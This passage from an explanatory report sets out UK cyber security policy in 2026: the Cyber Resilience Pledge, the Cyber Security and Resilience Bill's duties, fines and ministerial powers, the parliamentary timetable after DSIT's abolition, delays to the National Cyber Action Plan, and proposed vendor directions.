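Agarwal mentioned one specific step, a "Cyber Security Pledge" that he said was "still very much in place". Its proper name is the Cyber Resilience Pledge. It is a voluntary promise to carry out the three actions that ministers had requested in their October 2025 letter to large companies. The government announced it in April 2026 and launched it at Downing Street on 7 July, less than two weeks before Burnham took office. The official guidance, *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, turns the letter's requests into tasks, some with deadlines:

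| Action | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Make cyber security a board matter | Follow the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice; put every board member through NCSC training within three months, and then every year |
| Receive warnings of attack | Register for the NCSC's free Early Warning service within one month |
| Raise suppliers' security | Register for a tool that checks suppliers' Cyber Essentials certificates within two months; audit how many suppliers hold one; require certificates according to risk |

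Signatories must also publish the signed pledge on their websites and encourage their suppliers to take the same steps. The guidance mentions no penalty for breaking the pledge.

More than 60 organisations had signed the pledge at its launch, including Marks & Spencer, Nationwide and Vodafone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. The government had invited its 39 strategic suppliers to sign, and 20 had done so. The pledge is mainly for medium-sized and large organisations, which are supposed to pass its demands down to smaller ones. Many smaller organisations could still be reached, because the UK has more than five million businesses and DSIT counted fewer than 54,000 Cyber Essentials certificates in a year.

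The first list of signatories disappointed some observers. RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) quotes a comment that UK cyber policy often moves from research to a code of practice, then to a voluntary pledge, and finally to regulation. If too few companies sign, the government can argue that persuasion has failed. A company that follows Agarwal's advice may therefore be preparing for rules that do not exist yet.

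The pledge did survive the reorganisation. The change log for the official list of signatories, *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), records almost 70 additions between 10 July and 21 August, which roughly doubled the total. Tesco, Whitbread and Serco were among them, but most appear to be small IT and security firms. One of these, Agarwal's own company RightCue Consulting Services, joined on 24 July, shortly before he recommended the pledge.

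Companies now send their signed declarations to the cyber security team at DCMS. In November the department also made the third action cheaper by offering small and medium-sized firms a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). The discount should matter most to small suppliers whose larger customers have signed the pledge and now want to see a certificate.

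## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill require?

The Bill would require more companies to protect their computer systems and report serious intrusions within 24 hours. Regulators would get more information, more money and the power to impose larger fines. Ministers could extend the rules, or issue orders when national security was at risk. Most of the practical detail would come in rules and guidance written after the Bill became law. Ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025. The government's guide, *Summary of the Bill*, still gave the same outline on 30 June 2026, three weeks before Burnham took office.

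### The existing rules

The NIS Regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, such as the exchange points where internet networks connect, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Organisations covered must protect the systems their services depend on with "appropriate and proportionate" measures against hacking, power cuts and human error. They must also tell their regulator about incidents that significantly disrupt their services.

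The government has reviewed the regulations twice. The 2020 review found that they were raising standards, but unevenly between sectors. The 2022 review found that organisations reported few incidents because the definition of a "significant incident" was too narrow, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the government's case for new regulation. Under that definition, a hospital does not have to report hackers who have broken in and are waiting to lock its files, because nothing has stopped working yet.

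The regulations also leave out companies that other organisations have since come to depend on, such as managed service providers. An attacker who breaks into one of these providers can reach its customers. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords debate on 14 July 2026 said attackers had gained access to Marks & Spencer in April 2025 by tricking a managed service provider.

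The Conservative government proposed changes in 2022 but never introduced a bill, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* (2025). The UK regulations were based on a European Union directive that the EU has already replaced. The broader replacement, NIS2, has applied since October 2024.

### Which organisations the Bill would add

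| New group | Who would be covered | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service providers | Medium-sized and large firms | Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner's Office |
| Data centres | Those with at least 1 megawatt of power for IT equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Large load controllers, which remotely manage the electricity use of smart appliances such as car chargers | Those able to control at least 300 megawatts | The energy department and Ofgem in Great Britain; the Department of Finance in Northern Ireland |
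| Critical suppliers | Firms of any size that a regulator designates | Whichever regulator designates them |

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced to the UK Parliament, defines a managed service as one where the provider has a contract for the ongoing management of a customer's IT and connects to the customer's systems to do the work. This covers a firm that runs a helpdesk with remote access to a customer's laptops, but not one that only sells laptops. The provider can be based outside the UK.

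Small managed service providers are exempt. The minister told peers that medium-sized and large firms make up fewer than one in ten of the UK's providers but earn about 97.6% of the revenue. Revenue is an imperfect guide to risk, though, since a firm with a dozen staff may hold the passwords to a hospital's network. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would let the Information Commission bring a small provider under the rules if it posed a risk out of proportion to its size.

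The bill would let regulators designate a firm as a critical supplier if it directly supplies an organisation already under the rules, relies on computer systems to do so, and could disrupt essential or digital services badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. The regulator would have to consider whether the customer could buy elsewhere and whether existing duties already dealt with the risk. The firm could object before being designated and appeal to a tribunal afterwards. The government's main example of disruption through a supplier is the 2024 cyber attack on Synnovis, the NHS blood-testing company.

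DSIT estimated that 64 data centres would meet the thresholds. The bill would cover the government's own data centres, except those run by the intelligence agencies. The November 2025 text made Ofcom and the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology joint regulators of data centres, but the June 2026 summary lists only Ofcom.

DSIT put the law's cost to business at £137.7 million a year, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee. The department did not estimate the total benefit, because it could not predict how many attacks the law would prevent. The government estimates that an average significant attack costs almost £195,000, so the law would have to prevent about 700 a year to cover its cost. The number could be far lower, because an attack on a provider with hundreds of customers would cost much more than the average.

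### What regulators could do

Regulators could demand information from anyone likely to hold it, including companies they do not regulate. They could also make a company collect information it would not otherwise keep.

Regulators could recover the full cost of this work, including enforcement, from the companies they oversee. They would have to consult those companies on a charging scheme and publish what they collected and spent. A charge need not relate to work on the company that pays it, so a firm with a clean record might help fund an investigation into a competitor.

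The Bill has two levels of fine for breaking the NIS Regulations, and separate fines for disobeying ministers' national security orders. These are the maximums for a company in the November 2025 text:

| Failure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Lesser failures, such as not registering or not copying an incident report to the NCSC | £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Serious failures, such as poor security, not reporting an incident, not telling affected customers or ignoring a demand for information | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
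| Disobeying a national security direction | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; up to £100,000 a day if the failure continues |
| Withholding information about a direction or obstructing an inspection | £10 million; up to £50,000 a day if the failure continues |

The 10% limit would apply only after ministers made regulations defining turnover. Until then, the maximum fine would be £17 million. Daily fines could not take the total above the main limit.

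Before fining a company under the NIS Regulations, a regulator would have to consider the effect of the failure, what the company did to put it right and its past record. Narayan told MPs in committee that the government wanted "more meaningful penalties" that reflected the risk to society and the economy (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2026)).

### What ministers could do

The UK government lost its easiest way of updating the NIS Regulations when the country left the EU. The Bill would let ministers update them through secondary legislation. They could add a new sector if they considered it essential to the economy or to daily life, and set new security requirements. Regulations made this way could carry fines of up to 10% of turnover, compared with 4% under the Bill's own amendments. In most cases ministers would have to consult first and win a vote in both Houses.

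Ministers could also publish a statement of strategic priorities, which regulators would have to try to achieve. The government proposes this to remedy the unevenness the 2020 review found. A statement would normally stay unchanged for three years, unless there was a general election or a significant change in policy or in the threat.

The strongest power is the national security direction, which would let a secretary of state order a regulated company to do, or stop doing, something specific if this was necessary and proportionate to protect national security. The minister told peers that an organisation might have to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. A direction could also ban a product or require a company to remove it. It could override other regulatory duties, and the secretary of state could forbid the company to reveal that the direction existed.

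The safeguards rely heavily on the judgement of the minister giving the direction. The secretary of state would have to consult the company and show Parliament the direction, but could skip either step on national security grounds. No judge would have to approve a direction first.

The Bill gives nearly all these powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so Parliament did not have to rewrite them when Burnham abolished DSIT. Nandy, at DCMS, has been responsible for making the regulations since July.

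### An example: an intruder at a managed service provider

Suppose a managed service provider with 200 staff runs the IT of a hospital trust and 40 other organisations. At 9am on a Monday, its engineers realise that an intruder has stolen an administrator's password and got into the tool they use to manage customers' computers, but everything still works.

The existing regulations do not cover managed services, so the provider has no duty to report this. Cloud companies are covered, but they must report only incidents that have a substantial impact on their service. They have 72 hours to do so, and the ICO's *Report a NIS incident* only advises them to consider telling the NCSC as well.

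Under the Bill, the provider would have to assess whether the incident had affected the operation or security of the systems behind its service, and whether the impact in the UK was, or was likely to be, significant. Factors in judging significance include the number of users, the safety of their data and any effect on customers' own systems. An incident that let an intruder reach 41 organisations would almost certainly qualify, so the reporting period would start at 9am.

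| Deadline | Who must be told | What the provider must send |
|---|---|---|
| 9am Tuesday (24 hours) | Information Commission, with a copy to the NCSC | Its name, the service affected and brief details |
| 9am Thursday (72 hours) | Information Commission, with a copy to the NCSC | As far as it knows: when the incident happened, how long it lasted and whether it continues; its nature; its actual or likely impact, including abroad; whether an incident at another regulated company caused it; anything else that may help the regulator |
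| As soon as reasonably practicable after the full report | UK customers likely to suffer harm | What kind of incident it was and why the provider thinks it is likely to affect them |

The provider would have to take reasonable steps to work out which customers were at risk. It would consider disruption to their service, danger to their data and any other effect on their systems. If the stolen password gave access to only the hospital's network and five others, the provider might need to warn only those six customers.

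The duty to warn customers has no fixed deadline and begins only after the full report. The hospital could hear about the intruder more than three days after the provider did, even if the provider followed this rule. The Bill would let the provider warn customers sooner, and a careful customer would require earlier warning in its contract.

The hospital trust would also have to report if the intrusion was likely to have a significant effect on its own service. It would report to the health department rather than the Information Commission, within 24 hours and again within 72 hours of becoming aware of the intrusion. One stolen password could therefore lead to two sets of reports to two regulators, and the NCSC would receive copies of both.

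David McIlwaine, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said companies would need a well-rehearsed plan because they would have to start investigating at once to submit a full report within 72 hours. A provider that failed to report could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of turnover, or up to £10 million or 2% of turnover if it told the Information Commission but not the NCSC.

### From Act to working rules

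Only the ministers' powers to make regulations and a duty to review the law at least every five years would start on the day of Royal Assent, when the bill becomes law. The provisions on strategic priorities and information sharing would follow two months later. The rest would start only when ministers brought it into force through secondary legislation. This includes the incident reporting duties, the rules for data centres and managed service providers, cost recovery and the emergency powers of direction.

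The government planned to consult in 2026 on how to put the law into practice. It would then publish its response, put the regulations before Parliament and give companies time to adjust. The Bill sets out how a regulator would choose critical suppliers but leaves their duties to regulations, and the power to designate them cannot take effect until regulations impose those duties.

More detail would follow the regulations. Ministers could issue a code of practice recommending particular security measures. Ignoring the code would not in itself break the law, but regulators and courts would have to take the code into account. Each regulator would also have to publish guidance on what counts as "appropriate and proportionate" in its sector. Until then, the managed service provider in the example could not tell from the Act whether it needed staff to monitor its network at night.

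Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons noted that implementation was already due to run into 2029, so the whole system is unlikely to be in force before 2028 or 2029, even if Parliament passes the bill on time.

This is why it matters which department has the policy team. A consultation held before the Act takes effect can satisfy the legal duty to consult, so starting early can save months. Rod Latham's officials have to prepare that consultation and keep twelve regulators' approaches roughly consistent. If they lost staff or ministers' attention in the move to DCMS, the effect would probably show up in this work rather than in the votes in Parliament.

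### One regulator or twelve?

The government defends having twelve regulators by arguing that sectors face different risks. An energy company has to protect turbines and gas pipes, while a cloud company mostly has to protect software. Several of the twelve are ministries or devolved governments. The health department, for example, regulates the NHS in England.

Lord Birt, a former BBC director general, told the Lords in July that it was "frankly, preposterous" to expect twelve sector regulators to acquire the necessary expertise and keep it current. He argued that because networks are connected, an attacker who gets in at one point may be able to disable much of the system. He wanted a single "office for cyber resilience" to cover the public and private sectors and their technology suppliers. Baroness Harding and other peers either agreed or wanted one existing regulator to lead the rest.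 MPs had already questioned whether the regulators had enough staff and technical skill.

Stuart Davey, also of Pinsent Masons, replied that the sector regulators "understand the nuances of their sector best". Most have been building up cyber teams since the NIS Regulations began eight years ago, and a new body would have to replace that experience. He acknowledged that EU countries have named a single authority under NIS2, but warned that one regulator could be overwhelmed by reports from many industries. He also accepted that the UK's regulators could do more to learn from each other and act consistently.

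Davey's argument is stronger for specialised machinery, because an inspector of water treatment works needs to know how they operate, whichever body employs the inspector. Birt's is stronger for technology that every sector uses. The Bill already partly follows his approach, because the Information Commission would regulate managed service providers whichever industry they served. Critical suppliers are a harder case because several regulators could designate the same firm. The regulators would have to coordinate, but the firm would still answer to all of them.

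A new regulator would also need its own legislation, staff and budget while the existing ones were preparing for new duties. The Bill's combination of shared priorities, fuller funding and easier information sharing is quicker to set up. One weakness is that ministers could issue national security directions to independent regulators such as Ofcom, but not to regulators that are themselves ministers or devolved governments.

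### Should the law cover food and shops?

The NIS Regulations do not cover supermarkets and food manufacturers, and the Bill would not change that. These companies can use the NCSC's free guidance, but these rules do not require them to secure their systems or report attacks.

In June 2026, MPs debated a new clause that would have given ministers six months to bring industrial food production, large chains selling food and essential goods, and the manufacture of critical transport equipment within the Bill's scope. The clause's text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill went to the Lords without the clause. There, Viscount Colville of Culross said successful attacks on one or two big supermarket chains would throw the national food supply into crisis. He suggested a second tier of sectors that should prepare to come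 under the law later.

The government says it should regulate only where it must, and that the food industry is so varied that other measures suit it better. Narayan wrote to MPs about the exclusion on 14 July, according to the document list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Davey supported a narrow scope, pointing out that NIS2 defines food so widely that it covers far more than supermarkets, and that its definition of manufacturing may lead to "over-regulation".

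That is a good argument against copying the EU's definition, but a weaker one against covering the few chains that sell most of the country's food. Ministers cite the Marks & Spencer attack as a reason to regulate managed service providers. Yet the Bill would put duties on a retailer's IT provider and none on the retailer, even though a direct attack on a supermarket could cause the same shortages.

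Ministers could change this without another Act, as Davey noted. They would have to define which food businesses were essential, choose a regulator for them, consult, and win a vote in both Houses.

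## Did the reorganisation delay the Bill or other cyber plans?

The reorganisation did not visibly slow the Bill in Parliament. The Lords began examining it line by line in September, as planned before Burnham took office, and it was back in the Commons on 24 November. Two related pieces of work were delayed. The government had planned to consult on the Bill's detailed rules over the summer, but the industry was still waiting in September. The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 6 July, is now due in the week of 7 December. Starmer's resignation caused the first part of the plan's delay, before Burnham abolished DSIT, but the cause of the rest is unclear.

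### Why people expected a delay

James Morris, who heads the cyber security think tank CSBR, warned that abolishing DSIT could stall the Bill in Parliament and that regulation could lose focus if the government divided responsibility for it. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons questioned whether the team of officials behind the Bill would have enough continuity. The Lords committee stage was weeks away, and the government was due to launch consultations on key parts of the Bill during Parliament's summer recess.

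The two warnings need separate tests. Ministers and party managers find parliamentary time for a bill, and a government with a large majority can usually keep it moving even if officials are distracted. Consultations depend much more on officials, who have to write them. Morris's argument also had a weak premise, since Burnham moved responsibility for cyber regulation to DCMS without splitting it.

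The Institute for Government's evidence is about reorganisations in general. The cost of "hundreds of millions of pounds" that Dunlop mentions comes from a report the institute published in 2019, and she gives no separate estimate for DSIT. She does explain how reorganisations take up time. When DSIT took over digital government, it had trouble recruiting senior staff and had to reorganise itself again. In her view, it had only just got past these problems when Burnham abolished it. Officials and businesses must now wait for three ministries to work out who does what.

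Dunlop does not discuss the Bill or cyber security. The losses she describes were probably greater in the parts of DSIT that Burnham divided, such as AI policy, than in the cyber security team, which kept its director, staff and budget. But that team still had to settle into a new ministry with a different permanent secretary during the weeks when it was supposed to be preparing consultations.

### What MPs and peers asked

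Parliament complained early, but mostly about subjects other than cyber security. Peers used an urgent question in the Lords to press the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah's science committee was still waiting for ministers to confirm their portfolios. In her letter to them, she also asked when the transition would end and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Onwurah, a Labour MP, thought that spreading technology policy across government "has merit" but risked fragmented work and "vital issues slipping down the agenda". She gave a funding cut at the Jodrell Bank observatory as an example.

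Ministerial responsibility for cyber security was more settled than for science at that point. Patrick Vallance had left as science minister, and the business department repeatedly declined to confirm his successor, whom a Labour Party LinkedIn account had already named. Lloyd had been a minister at DCMS since 23 July. Her portfolio had not yet been announced, but Whitehall sources had told reporters that she would keep the cyber brief.

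The industry waited until mid-September for a fuller account. In the newsletter that confirmed the move, DCMS invited companies to a 45-minute online call where they could ask how the work was developing. The call was set for 24 September, nine weeks after DSIT was abolished.

Peers raised the subject again when they examined the Bill that month. They were concerned about accountability, clarity and effectiveness after DSIT's closure, according to *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), an interview by the security company NCC Group with its government affairs lead, Louise Horton. But Horton said the main cyber security measures and their direction had not changed.

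### The Bill's progress through Parliament

The dates up to early September in this table come from UK Parliament. Business Quarter gives the last two.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Ministers introduce the Bill in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading |
| 24 February | Commons committee stage ends |
| 14 May | Ministers reintroduce the Bill in a new session of Parliament |
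| 16 June | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 17 June | Lords first reading |
| 14 July | Lords second reading |
| 20–21 July | Burnham takes office and announces the end of DSIT |
| 1 September | Lords committee stage begins |
| October to November | Lords report stage and third reading |
| 24 November | Commons considers the Lords' amendments |
| 7 December | Lords due to consider the Commons' response |

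The Bill's longest pause came before Burnham took office. Sixteen weeks passed between the end of the Commons committee stage and the report stage, when the whole House can amend a bill. A new session of Parliament began during that time. DSIT still existed, and it told the industry in its May newsletter that the Bill would return in the new session.

By contrast, peers waited seven weeks between second reading and committee, although those weeks included the summer recess as well as the break-up of DSIT. The committee met on 1 and 3 September. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), a weekly guide to parliamentary business, listed further scrutiny for the week of 7 September. The committee stage was over by 15 September.

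In October the government lost two votes on the Bill in the Lords, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The defeats concerned regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers. The Bill was back in the Commons by 24 November, so they did not delay it for long. The Commons had taken seven months over the Bill, and the Lords took about five.

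This is good evidence against Morris's warning that the Bill could stall, but it cannot rule out a small delay. Governments usually announce the dates of later stages only a few weeks ahead, so a slip of two or three weeks would be hard to detect. Keeping Lloyd as minister probably helped prevent a stall.

The government's majority also made a long delay in the Commons unlikely. On 24 November, MPs rejected a change to one of the Lords' amendments by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Of the 93 MPs who supported the change, 86 were Conservatives and none were Labour. The Lords could still delay the Bill, because it will pass between the Houses until both agree on the same text.

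### When will the Bill become law?

The expected date of the Bill's Royal Assent slipped during 2026. In January, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading* (2026), from the telecoms trade association Comms Council UK, gave mid-2026 as the expected date. In late July, The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the government wanted the Bill passed by the end of the year. On 4 September, Horton thought early 2027 was likely.

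The abolition of DSIT did not cause the Bill's delay, because the Bill had already missed the January forecast before Burnham could affect it. It did not leave the Commons until mid-June, and the Lords did not hold their main debate until 14 July.

The later change, from the end of 2026 to early 2027, came after the reorganisation, but Horton does not connect the two. She emphasises the powers over suppliers that the government added in late August, days before the committee stage. She expected ministers to bring back a revised version in the autumn so that peers would have more time to understand it. Her estimate deserves some weight because she worked on cyber resilience at the Cabinet Office before joining NCC Group. However, July was when the government wanted the Bill to pass, while hers was an outsider's prediction, so the gap between the two dates does not measure a delay.

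If peers accept the Commons' position on 7 December, the Bill could become law before the end of the year. The government would then meet its July aim despite the reorganisation and its own late amendments. Another round or two between the Houses could push Royal Assent into January, which would make Horton right. The delay would matter little to most companies, because the new duties will not apply until ministers have made the detailed regulations.

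### What happened to the summer consultations?

Dowden's warning has proved more accurate than Morris's. The consultations he expected over the summer recess were meant to show companies how the law would work in practice. In early September, Horton expected the government to consult on much of the detail "either in late 2026 or 2027", so a delay of a few months was already likely six weeks after DSIT ended. In October, ministers tabled a further amendment on AI-related incidents, to be followed by secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

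The new timetable looks tight. Horton expected DCMS to introduce the secondary legislation in early 2027. If the consultation does not begin until then, officials will have little time to read the responses and revise the rules before Parliament sees them. The subjects she listed included security requirements, the thresholds for reporting incidents and any further detail on risky suppliers. These will determine what a company has to buy, whom it has to hire and which contracts it may need to change.

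A late consultation need not delay the law. In September, Horton still expected the rules to be fully in force by 2028–29, in line with Dowden's earlier timetable. The programme is long enough to make up a few lost months, but ministers may keep to the final date by giving companies less time to prepare.

The move to DCMS may have contributed to the delay. It happened during the recess, when the consultations were due to start, and the officials' new ministers had no published responsibilities for weeks. A consultation needs a minister's approval, and the department would have been reluctant to publish one before it was clear who would answer questions about it.

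The late amendments are at least as good an explanation for the delay. On 25 August, the government sent the Lords a supplementary memorandum justifying the extra powers it wanted. New or revised lists of amendments appeared on most working days from then until the committee met. The officials preparing the consultations probably did much of this work. Asking companies about supplier rules would also have been awkward while ministers were still deciding what the Bill should say about suppliers. The government has not said which of these problems, if either, was responsible.

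### The National Cyber Action Plan

The action plan had been delayed for longer. It began as an update to the 2022 National Cyber Strategy, and Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, promised it by the end of 2025. In January 2026 ADS, the trade body for aerospace, defence and security companies, expected it that spring. In April, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told an MP that it would appear "this summer" (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). By then the update had become an action plan, which was supposed to specify what the government would do and when.

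Officials eventually settled on Monday 6 July to launch the National Cyber Action Plan. Days beforehand, they postponed it because of uncertainty over who would lead the Labour Party, according to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis*. The Cyber Resilience Pledge, part of the same programme, still went ahead on 7 July. Officials may have treated the two differently because a new prime minister could more easily inherit a voluntary pledge than a strategy committing the government to dated actions.

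| Date of promise or report | Who gave the date | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pat McFadden | By the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | ADS | Spring 2026 |
| April 2026 | Dan Jarvis | Summer 2026 |
| Early July 2026 | Sources who spoke to The Record | 6 July |
| Late July 2026 | Liz Lloyd | Summer 2026 |
| Early November 2026 | Sources who spoke to The Record | Mid-November |
| Late November 2026 | Sources who spoke to The Record | 9 December |
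| 3 December 2026 | Cabinet Office | Week of 7 December |

The government had therefore missed two dates before Starmer resigned, and it then missed Lloyd's summer target and another in mid-November. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, describes the reasons for the latest postponement as unclear, and a government spokesperson would not discuss the timing. The most recent official statement, the Cabinet Office's press release *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), says Jarvis will launch the plan "next week".

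If the plan appears on 9 December, it will be just over five months later than the July date and more than 11 months later than McFadden's date. Starmer's resignation clearly caused the two weeks of delay before Burnham took office, and probably some of the delay in the following months. A new prime minister has good reason to read a national strategy before publishing it under his own name, and might want to change it.

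The abolition of DSIT is a weaker explanation for the delay to the plan than for the delay to the consultations. Jarvis was at the Cabinet Office when he promised the plan in April, and he is still the minister due to launch it. Burnham reorganised the Cabinet Office but did not abolish it. The disruption could still have slowed the plan, because the cyber security team that moved to DCMS would have supplied much of the material on businesses.

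The Budget may have delayed the action plan more than the reorganisation did. On 28 October, the chancellor funded the National Cyber Shield, which the Cabinet Office is now promoting alongside the plan. A plan published in September would have had to leave out that money or announce it early. This would explain why officials aimed for mid-November, but not why they missed that date as well.

By then politicians were complaining about the delay itself. On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by Russia, China and Iran. It also found that legislation was not keeping pace with the problems its inquiry had identified. Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, told Martin that the plan's continued absence was "not just frustrating, it is serious". She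 did not blame the reorganisation in the comments he reports.

Officials told Martin that the delays hid substantial work. Some evidence supports this. More than 140 firms had signed the pledge by mid-September, and DCMS launched its discount on Cyber Essentials for small firms on 3 November. Both could go ahead without a new strategy, but decisions that depended on the plan had to wait. People familiar with the plan told Martin that its most important details would be in the schedule for carrying it out.

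### Would the plans have slipped anyway?

Cyber policy was often delayed while DSIT existed. Officials had finished the core of the Bill in 2022, but Sunak's government left it out of the 2023 King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government means to pass, although DSIT was by then responsible for cyber security. Starmer's ministers were about to introduce the Bill in September 2025 when the cabinet was reshuffled, and it did not reach Parliament until November. A separate consultation on ransomware, planned for mid-2024, did not go ahead then because Sunak called a general election. Ministers now intend to put the ransomware measures into a National Security Bill, which Martin expects next year.

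The 2025 reshuffle is the most useful comparison. It changed ministers but left DSIT in place, and it still delayed the Bill by about two months. A change of prime minister in July 2026 would probably have delayed something even if Burnham had kept DSIT, which weakens the case for blaming the reorganisation. The 2025 delay also weakens Dunlop's case for DSIT on cyber security, because a dedicated technology ministry had not protected cyber policy from political upheaval.

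One possible reason is that ministers have rarely had much to lose by waiting. Tim Stevens, who leads cyber security research at King's College London, told The Record that British politicians treat it as "low politics". Jamie MacColl of RUSI said during the 2024 election campaign that cyber security would not get the political will it deserved until there was a major incident. The attack on Synnovis happened during that campaign, and neither main party discussed it in any detail.

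The Record's best-known example of the cost is the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025, the same month the reshuffle delayed the Bill. Production stopped for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The government underwrote a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers. The attack shows why cyber security deserves ministers' attention, but passing the Bill without delay would not have prevented it, because the Bill does not cover car manufacturing and its main duties would still have been years from taking effect.

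If low priority is the underlying problem, the move to DCMS could make future delays more likely, because Nandy has to fit cyber security around the BBC's charter and online safety. If DCMS publishes the consultations soon after Royal Assent, the summer's delay will look like a temporary effect of new ministers and late amendments. But ministers now have settled portfolios and the Bill's text is almost final, so those causes would no longer explain the delay if the consultations were still unpublished in spring 2027. The department's priorities would then be a more likely cause.

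## Did the content of cyber policy change under the new government?

The new government added to its predecessor's cyber security policy without reversing it. Ministers proposed two substantial new powers for the Bill, one to stop essential services from using suppliers that threaten national security and one to investigate cyber incidents involving AI. They also moved to limit which countries British regulators can share information with. SC Magazine UK's interviewees were right that the direction of policy would hold, but more than the timing changed. A company that had planned only for a later start date now also had to consider which suppliers ministers might ban.

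### What is a vendor direction?

On 24 August, five weeks after Burnham announced the end of DSIT, the government tabled 64 amendments to create vendor directions. These would let ministers order an essential service to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict or remove that supplier's products. The Bill already let ministers ban a product through a general national security direction, but that power is for cases where a compromise of a company's own systems threatens national security. A vendor direction would depend on the risk from the supplier, so ministers could issue one before anything had gone wrong.

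UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the clauses as Lloyd tabled them. Louise Horton of NCC Group expected ministers to bring back a revised version in the autumn, so the final law may differ in places.

Under the August text, a minister could give a vendor direction if they considered that a company's use of another firm's goods, services or facilities created, or could create, a national security risk. They would also have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate. Both conditions rest on the minister's own judgement, and the first covers products that a company has not yet bought.

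Before giving an order, ministers would have to make regulations specifying the company or type of company. They could choose companies covered by the NIS Regulations, companies doing any other activity they considered essential to the economy or daily life, and companies whose goods or services such an activity depended on. Parliament would normally vote on the regulations before they took effect. In an urgent case they could take effect at once, but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Parliamentary breaks of more than four days would not count towards the 28 days.

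Suppose a water company plans to buy remote sensors for its pumping stations from a firm with ties to a hostile state. At first, the company would decide whether to refer the purchase to the government. Officials would investigate within a time limit set by regulations, and that limit could pause if the company failed to answer a request for information. The minister would then consult the company and the supplier, unless doing so would harm national security. The minister could order the company not to buy the sensors or, if they were already in place, to disable or remove them within a reasonable period.

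The minister could also make the company appoint a security specialist to help it comply. The company would need written approval for its choice, and ministers could rely on a list of specialists published by GCHQ. Disobeying the order would carry the same penalties as disobeying a general direction.

Ministers will not use the power soon. In a memorandum that Parliament published in August, DCMS told the Lords committee on delegated powers that they would wait until the time limits were in law. The department said current intelligence justified only a voluntary scheme, but it wanted the option of later making referrals compulsory for purchases defined by their value, importance or supplier.

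### How does it differ from the powers used against Huawei?

The government modelled vendor directions on the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which ministers used to force equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of British 5G networks. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, identifies several differences:

| | Telecoms law of 2021 | Vendor directions, August 2026 text |
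|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Telecoms companies | Companies in energy, water, transport, health, data centres, digital infrastructure and managed services, plus others that ministers specify |
| Must ministers publicly designate the supplier as a risk first? | Yes | No |
| Must they send the supplier a copy of the order? | Yes | No |
| Must they publish a notice that they have given an order? | No | Yes, but the notice need not name the supplier |

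The notice would have to name the company that received the order and summarise the order's effect and the reasons for it. Ministers could leave out anything that might harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. If they considered it necessary and proportionate, they could also forbid the company to discuss the order, and forbid anyone they had consulted to mention the consultation. Each year they would tell Parliament how many orders they had given, in which sectors, and how many they had changed or withdrawn.

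A hospital or water company could therefore be publicly known to have received an order but not be free to say which supplier it concerned. Other customers of that supplier might keep buying the product because nobody had told them about the risk. Ministers could warn those customers privately or give them orders too, but a public designation under the 2021 law would reach all of them at once.

### The case for and against

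Lloyd said the powers meant ministers could "act before a threat materialises, not just after the damage is done". *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government regards suppliers with connections to hostile states as a "growing and serious" threat as attacks on essential services rise worldwide. DCMS added that ministers would otherwise need a new Act each time they wanted to deal with a dangerous supplier to a company outside the NIS Regulations.

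This is a good argument for having the power but a weaker one for secrecy, since ministers removed Huawei from 5G networks under a law that required them to name the supplier. Ministers may sometimes need secrecy, for example when the evidence against a supplier comes from a spy or an intercepted message, but they could withhold that evidence and still publish the supplier's name. Martin notes that security officials have pushed for more openness in other contentious cases, including the dispute over Apple's encryption of iCloud.

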